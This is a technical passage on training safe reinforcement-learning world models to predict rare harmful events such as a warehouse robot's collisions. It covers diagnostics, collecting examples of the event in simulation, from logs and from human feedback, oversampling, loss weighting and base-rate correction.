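The small bias of the cost heads is also weak evidence of event recall. A head that predicted 0.083 on every step of the StarCraft battle would have no average bias but would not identify any casualties. For the warehouse robot, a head that always outputs zero has a bias of only 0.0005 per step, less than the 0.004 that Shmueli and Shperberg report as an upper estimate for HalfCheetah. Their cost predictions must contain some useful information, since casualties fell when the policy used these predictions, but they did not measure how often the head predicts the steps on which a unit dies. They list this as an open question and propose measuring recall, the area under the precision-recall curve and the error in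 14-step cost on held-out replay data, which would not require retraining.

### When the cost head misses the event completely

A model that predicts a third too little cost still gives the policy a reason to avoid collisions, and a larger multiplier can make up for a uniform shortfall. A complete miss is different, as the one-step problem that Shmueli and Shperberg constructed makes clear. The limit on cost is zero, and there are two actions, here in the robot's terms:

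| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut past a kneeling person | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The policy maximises reward minus the multiplier β times predicted cost. The long way is worth 0. The head predicts zero cost for the shortcut, so the shortcut is worth 1 − β × 0 = 1 for any β. The policy takes the shortcut, and the real cost is 1. β is updated from real cost, so it rises by a fixed amount each time, but the shortcut is still worth 1 and the policy keeps taking it forever. If the head had predicted a cost of 0.1 for the shortcut, the policy would have switched to the long way once β passed 10.

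The example keeps the cost head fixed. In a full training cycle, the head may eventually learn from the real collisions, but only after people have been hit. The example also shows why a low imagined cost is poor evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues note more generally that meeting a cost condition inside the model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

### Tracing a missed event to its cause

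Two more classifiers help locate the fault. The first is a probe trained on equal numbers of collisions and safe steps to detect collisions from the frozen latent states. The second learns to detect them from the raw observations. If the probe succeeds where the cost head fails, the information is in the latent state and the head has not learned to use it. If the probe also fails, the information may be missing from the latent state, although a larger probe might still find it. The second classifier then shows whether the observations contained it.

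| Symptom on held-out episodes | Likely place of loss |
|---|---|
| The model predicts familiar collisions but misses a kind that the training episodes lack | Data |
| On posterior states, the cost head misses collisions that the probe finds | Training loss: collisions count for too little when the cost head learns |
| On posterior states, the cost head and the probe both miss collisions that the classifier on raw observations finds | Latent state |
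| Recall is high on posterior states, but falls well below that of a direct predictor as the rollout gets longer | Imagined rollout: the prior drops the relevant information |
| Rollouts barely change when the actions change, or the simulated robot leaves the commanded path | Imagined rollout: the model responds too weakly to actions |
| The average over many rollouts gives the right probability, but a handful of rollouts usually contains no collision | Sampling: there are too few rollouts |
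| The model predicts collisions within the rollout but misses later ones | Cost critic |
| The model ranks steps well, but its probabilities are wrong by a steady factor | Calibration: the event is present but has the wrong weight |

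## Collecting examples of the event

If the tests show that the model misses a kind of collision absent from its training episodes, it needs examples of that collision. Changing the weights of the existing data cannot supply them. A weighted training loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell_i ,$$

where ℓ is the loss on recorded step i and w is the weight of that step. If no recorded step shows the robot hitting a person kneeling in the aisle, the sum has no term for that collision, whatever the weights. Giving all 500 recorded collisions more weight makes the model fit scrapes along shelving and bumps into trolleys more closely, and any benefit for the kneeling person depends on extrapolation.

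Waiting for the event to happen is slow as well as harmful. Suppose the robot hits a kneeling person on average once in ten million steps. A buffer of a million steps has about a 90% chance of containing no such collision. The robot would have to drive about 30 million steps, or more than 800 hours, to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

There are several other places to get examples, and each has its own price and bias:

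| Source | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate risk in a simulator | Building the simulator and running it | Simulated contact, lighting and people differ from real ones |
| Existing failure logs | Cleaning and labelling, since the harm has already happened | The logs show how older robots failed, and minor incidents often go unreported |
| Human demonstrations | Many hours of paid work, plus the demonstrators' own accidents | People avoid the worst states |
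| Near misses | Logging a lot of ordinary operation and choosing a threshold | Every case ends in an escape |
| Generated scenarios | Computing time, and people to check the results | The scenarios inherit the gaps of the model that generated them |

### Causing accidents in a simulator

Developers can crash a simulated car as often as they like. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to train the driving system RaWMPC in the CARLA simulator (*Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

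RaWMPC's world model takes the last five observed steps and a candidate sequence of ten actions, each consisting of steering, throttle and brake, and predicts the ten states that would follow. Three decoders process each predicted state. The first labels regions of the scene by class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, and the second outputs the car's speed and position. The third, the event decoder, outputs a probability for each type of traffic event, such as a collision with a pedestrian. It also uses the first decoder's attention map, which shows where each class of object is, so its prediction of a vehicle collision depends mostly on the areas that contain vehicles.

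From these predictions, RaWMPC computes a score for each candidate n:

$$C_n = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \eta_k \Big( -D_{n,k} + \sum_j \lambda_j E_{n,k,j} \Big), \qquad \eta_k = \max\big(2^{\,1-k},\, 1/8\big).$$

D is how much closer the car gets to its destination on step k, and E is the predicted probability of event type j. The severity λ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for violating a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. The factor η is smaller for later steps, so a collision predicted with probability 1 adds 30 to the score on the first predicted step but only 3.75 on each step from the fourth onward. Sun and colleagues call C a cost, but unlike the environment's cost signal, it also includes progress toward the destination.

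Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The world model warms up on logged driving, which makes up 10% of the training data. These logs contain no violations, so the event decoder's target is zero at every step.
2. In the simulator, the program draws 50 candidate action sequences, predicts the outcome of each and ranks them by C.
3. It picks one of three modes at random. The random mode can choose any of the 50 candidates, the good mode chooses among the five with the lowest cost, and the bad mode among the five with the highest.
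4. The simulated car carries out all ten actions of the chosen candidate. Executing a whole sequence gives a dangerous manoeuvre time to reach its consequences.
5. The simulator reports what happened, including any collision, and the program trains the world model and its decoders on the result.

Two numbers control the choice of mode:

$$P(\text{random}) = \varepsilon_1, \qquad P(\text{bad}) = (1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad P(\text{good}) = (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2).$$

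ε₁ falls linearly from 1 to 0, while ε₂ rises linearly from 0 to 0.3. Training therefore starts with purely random driving and ends with 30% high-cost and 70% low-cost sequences. If both schedules run for the whole of the simulator training, the random mode supplies half of all sequences, the good mode 40% and the bad mode only 10%.

Within a mode, the program does not always take the most extreme candidate. It draws from the five with probabilities

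$$P(n \mid \text{good}) \propto e^{-C_n/0.5}, \qquad P(n \mid \text{bad}) \propto e^{\,C_n/1.0},$$

after removing high-cost sequences that are useless as examples, such as those with impossible jumps in the controls. The purpose is variety, since always taking the worst candidate could fill the data with one extreme type of crash. The severity of 30 limits this variety, however. If one candidate's predicted collision probability on the first step is ten percentage points higher than another's, its cost is 3 higher, and the bad mode is about 20 times as likely to choose it.

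### Hazards that the ranking cannot find

The bad mode depends on the predictions it is supposed to improve. During the warm-up, the event decoder's only target is zero. If it then outputs zero for everything, C depends on progress alone, and the "high-cost" candidates are those that brake or turn away from the destination, which may well be the safest of the 50. Random driving therefore has to produce the first collisions. Once the decoder has learned to predict collisions with parked cars, for example, the bad mode can produce many more of them.

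The same problem returns for every new kind of hazard. A model that predicts no cost for the kneeling person scores an aisle with that person in it the same as an empty one, so the bad mode is no more likely to choose that aisle. If a random sequence in the simulator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the person, 5,000 random sequences have about a 39% chance of hitting them at least once. This random search has stopped by the end of training, when ε₁ is zero.

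The good mode may find some of these hazards by accident. It favours fast progress, and if the person is kneeling on the direct route to the next shelf, the score does not penalise the robot for driving straight through. It won't find hazards off the usual routes this way. Developers can also place known hazards in the simulator, or send the robot where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, although the models may all make the same wrong prediction.

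### The contribution of the high-cost sequences

On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, RaWMPC reached a driving score of 88.31 and completed 70.48% of the routes. The driving score, the benchmark's main measure, penalizes collisions and broken traffic rules. HiP-AD, the best earlier system in the comparison, scored 86.77 with a success rate of 69.09%. The gap in success rate is about three routes, which could easily be chance. HiP-AD also has a different architecture and learns by imitating expert drivers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of deliberate risk.

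Sun and colleagues tested that separately by changing only how the system collects its data:

| Data collection in the simulator | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, low-cost and high-cost sequences | 88.31 | 70.48% |
| Random and low-cost sequences | 83.86 | 61.74% |
| Random sequences only | 70.41 | 46.82% |

Removing the bad mode lowered the driving score by 4.45 points and the success rate by 8.74 percentage points, or about 19 routes. If the routes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in twenty, so the evidence that deliberate risk helps is reasonable but not overwhelming. The good mode made a bigger difference. It accounts for about three quarters of the total gain in driving score over random driving, presumably because a car that crashes at the first corner never records the rest of the route.

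The share of safe logged driving mattered less. With total training data fixed, a 10% share of logs gave the best result. The driving score was 87.34 with no logs and 86.95 with a 30% share. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline at 30% to safe logs leaving less room for dangerous examples, but the differences are small.

A higher driving score does not prove that the model predicts more events, and the comparison of data-collection methods doesn't include event recall. For the complete system, Sun and colleagues do report it:

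| Event | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Traffic-sign violation | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

These figures also reveal how common the events were in the test data. With recall R, precision P and accuracy A, the event rate is

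$$p = \frac{1-A}{1 - 2R + R/P}.$$

This gives event rates of about 4% for pedestrian collisions and 11% to 16% for the other events, far above those of ordinary driving. If pedestrian collisions were as rare as the warehouse robot's event, at 1 in 2,000, precision would fall from 52% to about 1% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. The recall of 99% is encouraging, but whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on the setting.

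### Raising the rate of chance events

The idea of making rare events more common in a simulator is much older than RaWMPC. In 2008, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, worked out how to do this without distorting what the program learns. They considered events that happen regardless of the agent's action, such as a gust of wind or a broken cable. From state s, the event occurs with a small probability ε, and the next state s′ follows the distribution

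$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\, f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\, g(s' \mid s),$$

where f describes normal operation and g describes the event. The simulator replaces ε with a higher probability ε̂. To correct for this, the learning rule multiplies what it observes after each step by an importance weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event occurs} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

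Suppose a box falls from a warehouse shelf on 1 step in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. Each step with a falling box then gets a weight of 0.001, and every other step gets a weight of about 1.11. In 100,000 simulated steps, about 10,000 boxes fall, with a combined weight of about 10, the number that would have fallen at the natural rate. The falls therefore have the correct influence on the average, but the program learns from about 10,000 different falls instead of about 10.

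Frank and colleagues also adjusted ε̂ during learning. Their algorithm tracks how much of a state's estimated value comes from the event and how much from normal operation, then sets ε̂ to the event's share. A rare event therefore gets many samples if it does serious harm, and a harmless event gets few even if it is frequent.

One test of this used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each cable failed about once in four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days per cable. Its estimate of the network's long-run value settled quickly. The standard method's estimate fluctuated widely and converged much more slowly, although it reached the same value in longer runs.

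This test involved estimating the value of a fixed policy without a learned world model, but the same weights could correct the training loss of a cost head. This correction requires that the true event rate is known and that the event doesn't depend on the agent's action. Falling boxes may be independent of the robot's actions, but collisions with shelving depend on how it steers. A simulator could make workers step out from behind shelves more often and let the robot's actions determine whether a collision follows.

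Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) modifies the environment's transition probabilities more generally, so that a simulation visits the rare states often. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the altered probabilities depend on the current state. It also combines several altered distributions, because a system can fail in several unrelated ways. *FIRE* (2022) uses the weights of Frank and colleagues to learn a policy for coping with failures in edge computing.

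### Learning from weaker agents

Existing failure logs come largely from older systems, which failed more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that such failures can help find a better agent's failures. In one of their experiments, agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would produce almost no examples.

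They therefore trained a network on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The network predicted the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions and information about the agent at that stage, such as the training iteration. To test the final agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the median humanoid agent, this took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

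The method works even if the network misestimates the overall failure rate. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g describes how likely failures are under starting conditions x, and h describes how often agent θ fails. The weaker agents' failures provide information about g, and an error in h does not change which starting conditions rank highest. For the warehouse robot, logs from the period with 1 collision in 2,000 steps contain ten times as many examples per step as those from the later period with 1 in 20,000. The older logs can help show where collisions happen, but estimating the current collision rate requires current data.

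Collisions caused by an old policy can be even more useful to a world model than to a failure predictor. A world model predicts what follows from a given state and action, so these collisions are still correct examples of what the actions do, unless the robot's brakes or bumper change.

Failure logs cover only known ways of failing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways unlike earlier failures. They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the final agent from the starting conditions of its past failures. For the humanoid, this usually found failures much faster than random testing, but in one case none of the old conditions caused a failure, although the agent could still fail from others. In the racing task, very few of the old training conditions could occur in the test, and none of them made the agent crash. A team that tested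 its robot only on past failures could therefore wrongly conclude that it had become safe.

Uesato and colleagues studied testing, but they point out that developers can also add failures found in testing to the training data. Developers then need different failures for the final test.

### Asking people about hypothetical accidents

People can often recognise a dangerous situation without having been in it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that uses this ability. A world model generates hypothetical trajectories, a person labels their steps as good, unsafe or neutral, and a separate network learns to predict the labels. The agent then uses that network's output as its reward.

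The program searches for four kinds of trajectory. One kind maximises disagreement among several reward networks, another maximises novelty, and a third maximises predicted reward, to expose cases where the network wrongly approves of something. The fourth minimises predicted reward, which adds unsafe behaviour to the data. In each case, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

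where J measures one of these properties and p is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic. A small one allows stranger and perhaps more informative ones.

In a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap in the far corner, ReQueST's network learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never fell into the trap. Agents that learned only from real trajectories had not encountered the trap during training, and 75% of their test runs failed. However, the task was very favourable to the method. A state was a position on a map, and Reddy and colleagues set λ to zero, so ReQueST could get labels for any position, including ones the agent could not have reached. A program with access to the correct labels also replaced the human. In a car-racing game with images, the best results came from the opposite setting, which allowed only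 trajectories that were possible under the model.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to cover it thoroughly but avoid danger. Their 15,000 trajectories trained the world model. A contractor then spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve of how good or bad each moment was.

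A standard model-free agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including those during data collection. All of its falls during training were accidents by the contractors. The ReQueST agent did worse at the task itself, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state and repeated the procedure, including the human feedback. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that a model needs examples of the event, because the agent could stay away from the edge without a model that simulated falling. The contractors had drawn negative values for being near the edge, and the safe trajectories included many examples of this.

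The same approach could fail for the warehouse robot. If the worker vanishes from the model's rollout just before the robot reaches her, the person watching the clip sees an empty aisle and approves. People can label a predicted situation as bad, but their labels can't repair a rollout that leaves the situation out.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions and can be collected without hurting anyone. They can be enough in settings like the arena experiment, where danger increased gradually as the agent approached a visible edge. Rahtz and colleagues give a counterexample, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so a person has hardly any intermediate states to mark as risky. For such cases, they suggest training on plastic cups in the hope that the model will generalise.

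Near misses are also a biased sample, because something prevented the collision in every one. In a log of close calls between the robot and workers, either the robot braked or the worker jumped aside each time. A model trained only on this log may learn that a close approach is always followed by an escape. In the dashcam test, Vista and GEM often generated escapes where the real cars had crashed.

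Raising the near-miss threshold above the 1.5 seconds that Qu and colleagues used would produce more examples, but more of them would be ordinary driving. For the robot, near misses are probably most useful for learning which situations lead up to a collision. A smaller number of real or staged contacts would show what happens when a collision isn't avoided.

### Models that imagine success

A world model trained mostly on successful attempts may not predict failures. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, describes a robot arm that tried to pick up a milk carton and failed. Given the same task, the world model generated a clean grasp and a successful lift, even though the instruction said the attempt would fail. The video had no visible flaws, so a test of image quality would not have caught the error. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data in which most attempts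 succeeded. This is a single case, but it is consistent with the results of a larger experiment.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures this optimism on 484 failed attempts from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. After fine-tuning on the official LIBERO data, the world model was optimistic on 80% of the failures. The proposed remedy, CureWM, alters the actions in successful demonstrations, from slightly to severely, and carries them out to see which fail. Fine-tuning on the original demonstrations and the altered attempts, both failed and successful, reduced optimism to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models.

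Tests on a physical arm used a different measure, based on distances between latent states. By that measure, 90% of predicted failures looked like successes after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, compared with 33% after CureWM. In both settings, about a third of failures still looked like successes in the improved models' predictions.

The type of failure mattered as well as the number. *World Models Dream of Success* compares CureWM's failures with failures newly collected from the robot's own policy, using the same number of failures per task, the same successful examples and the same amount of training. The difference between the values the model assigned to successes and to failures was 0.124 with CureWM's failures and only 0.014 with the policy's own. This measure also guards against a model that avoids optimism by always predicting failure, because such a model could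 not tell the two outcomes apart.

A likely reason for the difference is that CureWM's failures closely match some of its successes, with the same start and only the actions changed. The model therefore cannot use the background or the position of the carton to predict the outcome. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be to take a simulated trip that narrowly clears a shelf, repeat it with the steering shifted by 2, 5 and 10 centimetres, and record which versions make contact. A collision log from normal operation rarely contains such pairs.

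### Generated accidents

A video model could in principle generate thousands of accidents without a simulator or a real crash. Sun and colleagues mention that generated driving data might help systems that learn by imitation, especially with rare scenes such as traffic accidents. But a generator trained mostly on uneventful driving is likely to be biased toward good outcomes, like the robot models above, and a world model trained on its output would learn the same bias.

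Real accident footage can improve the generator. In the dashcam test, the model trained partly on accident videos reproduced far more of the real collisions than Vista and GEM did. But the test did not measure whether a cost head would catch more real collisions after training on generated ones, which is the result that would justify using generated collisions. A direct test would train one cost head with generated accidents and another without them, then compare recall and false alarms on real accidents that neither the cost heads nor the generator had used.

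Until such a test succeeds, it is safer to check generated accidents before adding them to the training data. A person can label a generated clip, or a simulator can replay the situation to establish what would really follow, as CureWM does with its altered actions. If a generated video shows the robot stopping in half its real braking distance and is added unchecked, the model learns the wrong braking distance.

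### From the simulator to the real system

A world model that learns from simulated collisions also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the predicted braking distance will be too short. If simulated workers always walk at the same speed, the model will be wrong about people who freeze or turn back. These mistakes may be worse for accidents than for ordinary driving, because developers can check a simulator against hours of normal operation but have few real collisions to compare it with.

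Sun and colleagues tested a smaller change, from sunny to rainy weather within CARLA. They trained RaWMPC and three imitation-learning systems either in both kinds of weather or in sunny weather alone, then tested them all in rain. The table shows the driving scores.

| System | Trained on sun and rain | Trained on sun only | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWMPC | 53.67 | 41.36 | 23% |
| SimLingo | 51.69 | 33.49 | 35% |
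| WoTE | 36.54 | 28.65 | 22% |
| LAW | 34.54 | 23.58 | 32% |

RaWMPC had the highest score in both cases, and Sun and colleagues credit its training on risky behaviour. The drop only partly supports this, because WoTE lost no more than RaWMPC did, even though it wasn't deliberately trained on risky behaviour. After training on sunny weather alone, RaWMPC completed only 10.83% of the rainy routes. Moving from a simulator to real roads could well have a larger effect than this change of weather within one simulator.

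Sun and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to real driving to future work. They scored slightly higher than earlier systems on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. This result is weak evidence on whether simulated crashes prepare a model for real ones, because they trained on NAVSIM recordings for that test and the other vehicles in it do not react to the car. For the warehouse robot, the few real collisions on record may be most valuable as a test set for checking whether training on simulated collisions raises recall on real ones.

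Some deliberate failures are acceptable on real hardware. When a robot arm misses a milk carton, someone puts the carton back and the experiment continues. The warehouse robot could likewise drive slowly into a foam dummy or an empty box, and the recordings would help correct the simulator's contact physics. The developers should include these collisions when they evaluate the method. Latyshev and colleagues do this by reporting the average cost per step over all of training, as well as the cost of the finished agent.

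Deliberately risking a failure is unacceptable when it could injure someone or cause irreversible damage, even if the training method reduces accidents. A method with one-twentieth as many falls as the model-free agent in the arena would still have had dozens, and no warehouse could accept dozens of collisions with people as training data. Examples of the kneeling person therefore have to come from simulation, a dummy or records of past accidents. These sources will leave out some cases, so the robot also needs a separate safeguard, such as a speed limit near people.

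## Oversampling and weighting the event in training

Even after the robot has recorded enough kinds of collision, collisions remain a tiny share of the training data. A designer can increase their influence by oversampling, which draws event data into training batches more often than it occurs in the buffer, or by loss weighting, which gives errors on event data more weight in the loss. Either method can raise event recall, but both also change the probabilities the model learns and can lead it to memorise the few collisions it has.

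### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is to reserve part of every batch for the event. With batches of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long, the warehouse robot's program could work as follows.

1. When the bumper switch trips, copy a 64-step sequence containing the collision into a separate event buffer. Put the collision at a random position in the sequence, after at least the 14 steps that the robot needs to stop.
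2. Wait until the event buffer holds a minimum number of incidents, say 50, so that the first few don't dominate training.
3. For each batch, draw 14 sequences uniformly from the main buffer and 2 from the event buffer.
4. Record how much more often this procedure draws each step than uniform sampling would. Later corrections need this ratio.

Without the random position, a recurrent network could learn to predict the collision by counting steps. If each event sequence contains one collision step, a batch now averages about 2.4 collision steps instead of 0.5.

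*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to several kinds of event. Each kind has its own table, with a condition that identifies the event, a history length, a capacity and a fixed share of the batch. When the condition is met, the program copies the event and the steps before it into the table. A default table holds all the data. The history matters because replaying only the event would teach the agent little about the states that lead to it. A world model also needs the history because its prior has to predict the collision from the robot's approach.

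Another option is to let the learner's errors determine what it trains on. In prioritised replay, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, the program draws step i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon .$$

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The small constant ε gives every step some chance of selection, and setting α = 0 makes sampling uniform.

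Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, adapted this method to Dreamer's world model. Their program draws each step in proportion to

$$p_i = C\,\lambda^{v_i} + \big(|L_i| + \epsilon\big)^{\alpha},$$

where v counts how often training has used the step and L is the world model's loss on it. With their settings, C = 10,000 and λ = α = 0.7, the first term falls to about 280 after ten uses and about 8 after twenty. From then on, the loss has more influence.

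This loss is the sum of the image, reward and divergence terms, so adding a cost term may not help much. Suppose the loss on an ordinary step is 100, nearly all of it from the image. If the cost head gives a real collision a probability of 1 in 2,000, it adds 7.6 nats to the loss, which raises the second term of the priority by only about 5%. If the formula used only the cost head's loss, that term would be about 100 times as large for the missed collision as for a safe step.

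Finally, the program can leave the sampling alone and weight the loss by class frequency. Nguyen and Lee (2025) did this in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*. Their agent is a courier in a grid game who has to fetch a message, deliver it and avoid an enemy. They group episodes by total reward, which is 1.5 for a win and −0.5 or −1 for a loss, and multiply the losses for predicting the reward and the end of the episode by

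$$w_c = \sqrt{N / n_c},$$

where N is the number of episodes in the buffer and n_c is the number in class c. If 200 of 10,000 episodes ended with −1, each of those would get a weight of about 7. Applied to the robot's steps, the formula gives a collision a weight of about 45, so that collisions make up about 2.2% of the total weight. Without the square root, collisions would get half of the total weight, which is a lot for 500 examples.

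### Sampling and weighting compared

Oversampling and weighting have the same average effect on the model if the weights match. Let g be the gradient of the loss on step i, which determines how that step changes the network, and let q be the probability of drawing the step from a buffer of N steps. The expected gradients are

$$\text{oversampling: } \sum_i q_i\, g_i, \qquad\qquad \text{weighting: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\, g_i .$$

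Oversampling and weighting give the same expected gradient when w = Nq, where w is the weight on a step's loss, q is the probability of sampling that step, and N is the number of steps in the dataset. For collisions to count as 10% of the training data instead of 0.05%, each collision step needs a weight of 200 and each safe step a weight of 0.90.

Weighting and oversampling differ much more in individual batches. With weighting, about 60% of the robot's batches contain no collision, and about 31% contain exactly one collision step, which carries 18% of the batch's total weight. With oversampling of individual steps, a batch of 1,024 contains about 102 collision steps, give or take 10, so the gradient is much steadier than with weighting.

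Many training programs also limit the size of the gradient. Nguyen and Lee, for example, cap the norm of their world model's gradient at 30. If a heavily weighted collision pushes the gradient over the cap, the program shrinks the whole update, which cancels part of the weight. Oversampling is less likely to cause this because it adds many moderate contributions instead of one large one.

Weighting has the advantage that it can change a single term of the loss, whereas oversampling a sequence increases its influence on every term. For example, a designer can multiply the cost term by 200 on collision steps and leave the image and divergence terms as they are.

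In Dreamer, oversampling also affects the policy, because imagined rollouts start from states in the replayed batch. If 2 of 16 sequences come from the event buffer, an eighth of the rollouts start in the seconds around a collision. This may give the policy useful practice, but it means that oversampling changes both the world model's training data and the policy's starting states. Kauvar and colleagues suggest trying separate priorities for training the world model and the policy.

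In a very large network, either method may lose influence as training goes on. Once the cost head assigns a recorded collision a probability of 99.99%, the loss on that step is 0.0001 nats, and a weight of 200 raises it only to 0.02. The weight has helped the network fit that collision sooner, but detecting an unfamiliar collision depends on how the network generalises. Regularisation or early stopping should preserve more of the weight's effect, because both keep the network from fitting every example perfectly.

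### Repeating 500 collisions

Over 100,000 batches, the program draws about 102 million steps. With uniform sampling, it uses each of the million steps in the buffer about 100 times. If collision steps make up 10% of the draws, it uses each of the 500 collision steps about 20,000 times and each safe step about 92 times.

This much repetition makes memorisation more likely. If one of the 500 collisions happened beside a blue crate, the network can lower its loss by learning to associate that crate with collisions. Loss weighting has the same problem, because it gives each collision the same total influence in about 100 large updates instead of 20,000 small ones.

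A model that has memorised its training collisions has higher recall on them than on held-out ones. A designer can train with collision shares of 0.2%, 1% and 10%, for instance, and choose the share with the best recall on the validation set at a fixed false-alarm rate. If increasing the share raises training recall but lowers validation recall, the training data needs more varied collisions, not a larger share of them.

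A 10% share of collision steps may not be possible with full sequences. If each 64-step sequence contains one collision step, a batch of only event sequences has a collision share of 1.6%. Reaching 10% would require shorter sequences, an additional loss weight, or a cost head that trains on individual latent states. The procedure that reserves 2 of 16 sequences for events oversamples much less, using each of 500 isolated collision steps about 490 times in 100,000 batches.

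### Correcting the base rate

A cost head that trains on 10% collisions learns probabilities for a world in which 10% of steps are collisions. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π be the real share of collisions, ρ their share in training, and x the latent state. The odds of a collision in the two data sets are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{collision})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{collision})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

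Here p is the real probability and p′ is the head's output. If the program draws uniformly within each of the two groups, oversampling does not change what collisions or safe steps look like, so the first fraction is the same in both equations. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p'}{1-p'}, \qquad k = \frac{\rho\,(1-\pi)}{\pi\,(1-\rho)} .$$

For the robot, π is 0.0005, ρ is 0.1 and k is about 222. The corrected probabilities are far lower than the outputs:

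| Output of the cost head | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 31% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

The program can apply this correction without retraining by subtracting ln 222, or about 5.4, from the head's log-odds. The same formula works for a loss weight that gives collisions the same share. Without the correction, a head that cannot tell the steps of a rollout apart would predict a collision probability of 0.1 at each of 15 steps, giving the rollout a total cost of 1.5 instead of 0.0075.

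A single value of k is not enough if the program draws whole sequences, because it then also oversamples the safe steps just before a collision. In those states, oversampling inflates the head's predicted odds by less than a factor of k, so dividing the odds by k would understate the risk as the robot approaches a collision. The designer can weight each step in inverse proportion to how often the program draws it, or fit the correction on validation episodes with the natural mix of steps.

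### Bias from selecting by outcome

Oversampling can also teach the transition model, the part of the world model that predicts the next latent state, the wrong probabilities. Suppose a sharp turn on a wet floor makes the robot slip 1% of the time. If the program draws turns that ended in a slip 20 times as often as the others, slips make up

$$\frac{20 \times 0.01}{20 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 17\%$$

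of the turns in training, and the model learns that figure. In general, a sampling weight w that depends on the next state s′ changes the learned distribution to

$$p'(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{w(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{u} w(u)\,p(u \mid s,a)} .$$

The error grows over a rollout. In 15 such turns, the real chance of at least one slip is 14%, but the model predicts about 94%.

Correcting the prior after training is harder than correcting the cost head. The cost head has one output for the collision, but the prior spreads its prediction over many latent variables, and none of them has to correspond to a slip.

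Kompella and colleagues point out that this bias disappears if the environment is deterministic, because each action then has only one possible outcome. But a warehouse with deterministic physics can still look random to the robot. If the camera can't see the oil that makes the robot slip, the model can only estimate the probability of a slip, and selecting slips for training distorts that estimate.

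The importance weights that Frank and colleagues used for simulated events also remove this bias. Each step's loss is multiplied by 1/(Nq). With a 10% collision share, each collision step gets a weight of 0.005 and each safe step about 1.11. The expected gradient is then the same as under uniform sampling. Collisions therefore have no more total influence than before, so full correction makes the gradient steadier but leaves the imbalance in the loss unchanged.

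Schaul and colleagues use a partial correction, raising 1/(Nq) to an exponent that starts at 0.4 or 0.5 and increases to 1 by the end of training. They reason that a small bias matters less early on, when the policy and its value estimates are changing anyway. For the robot, an exponent of 0.5 would leave some of the bias, and each collision step would still have about 15 times the influence of a safe step.

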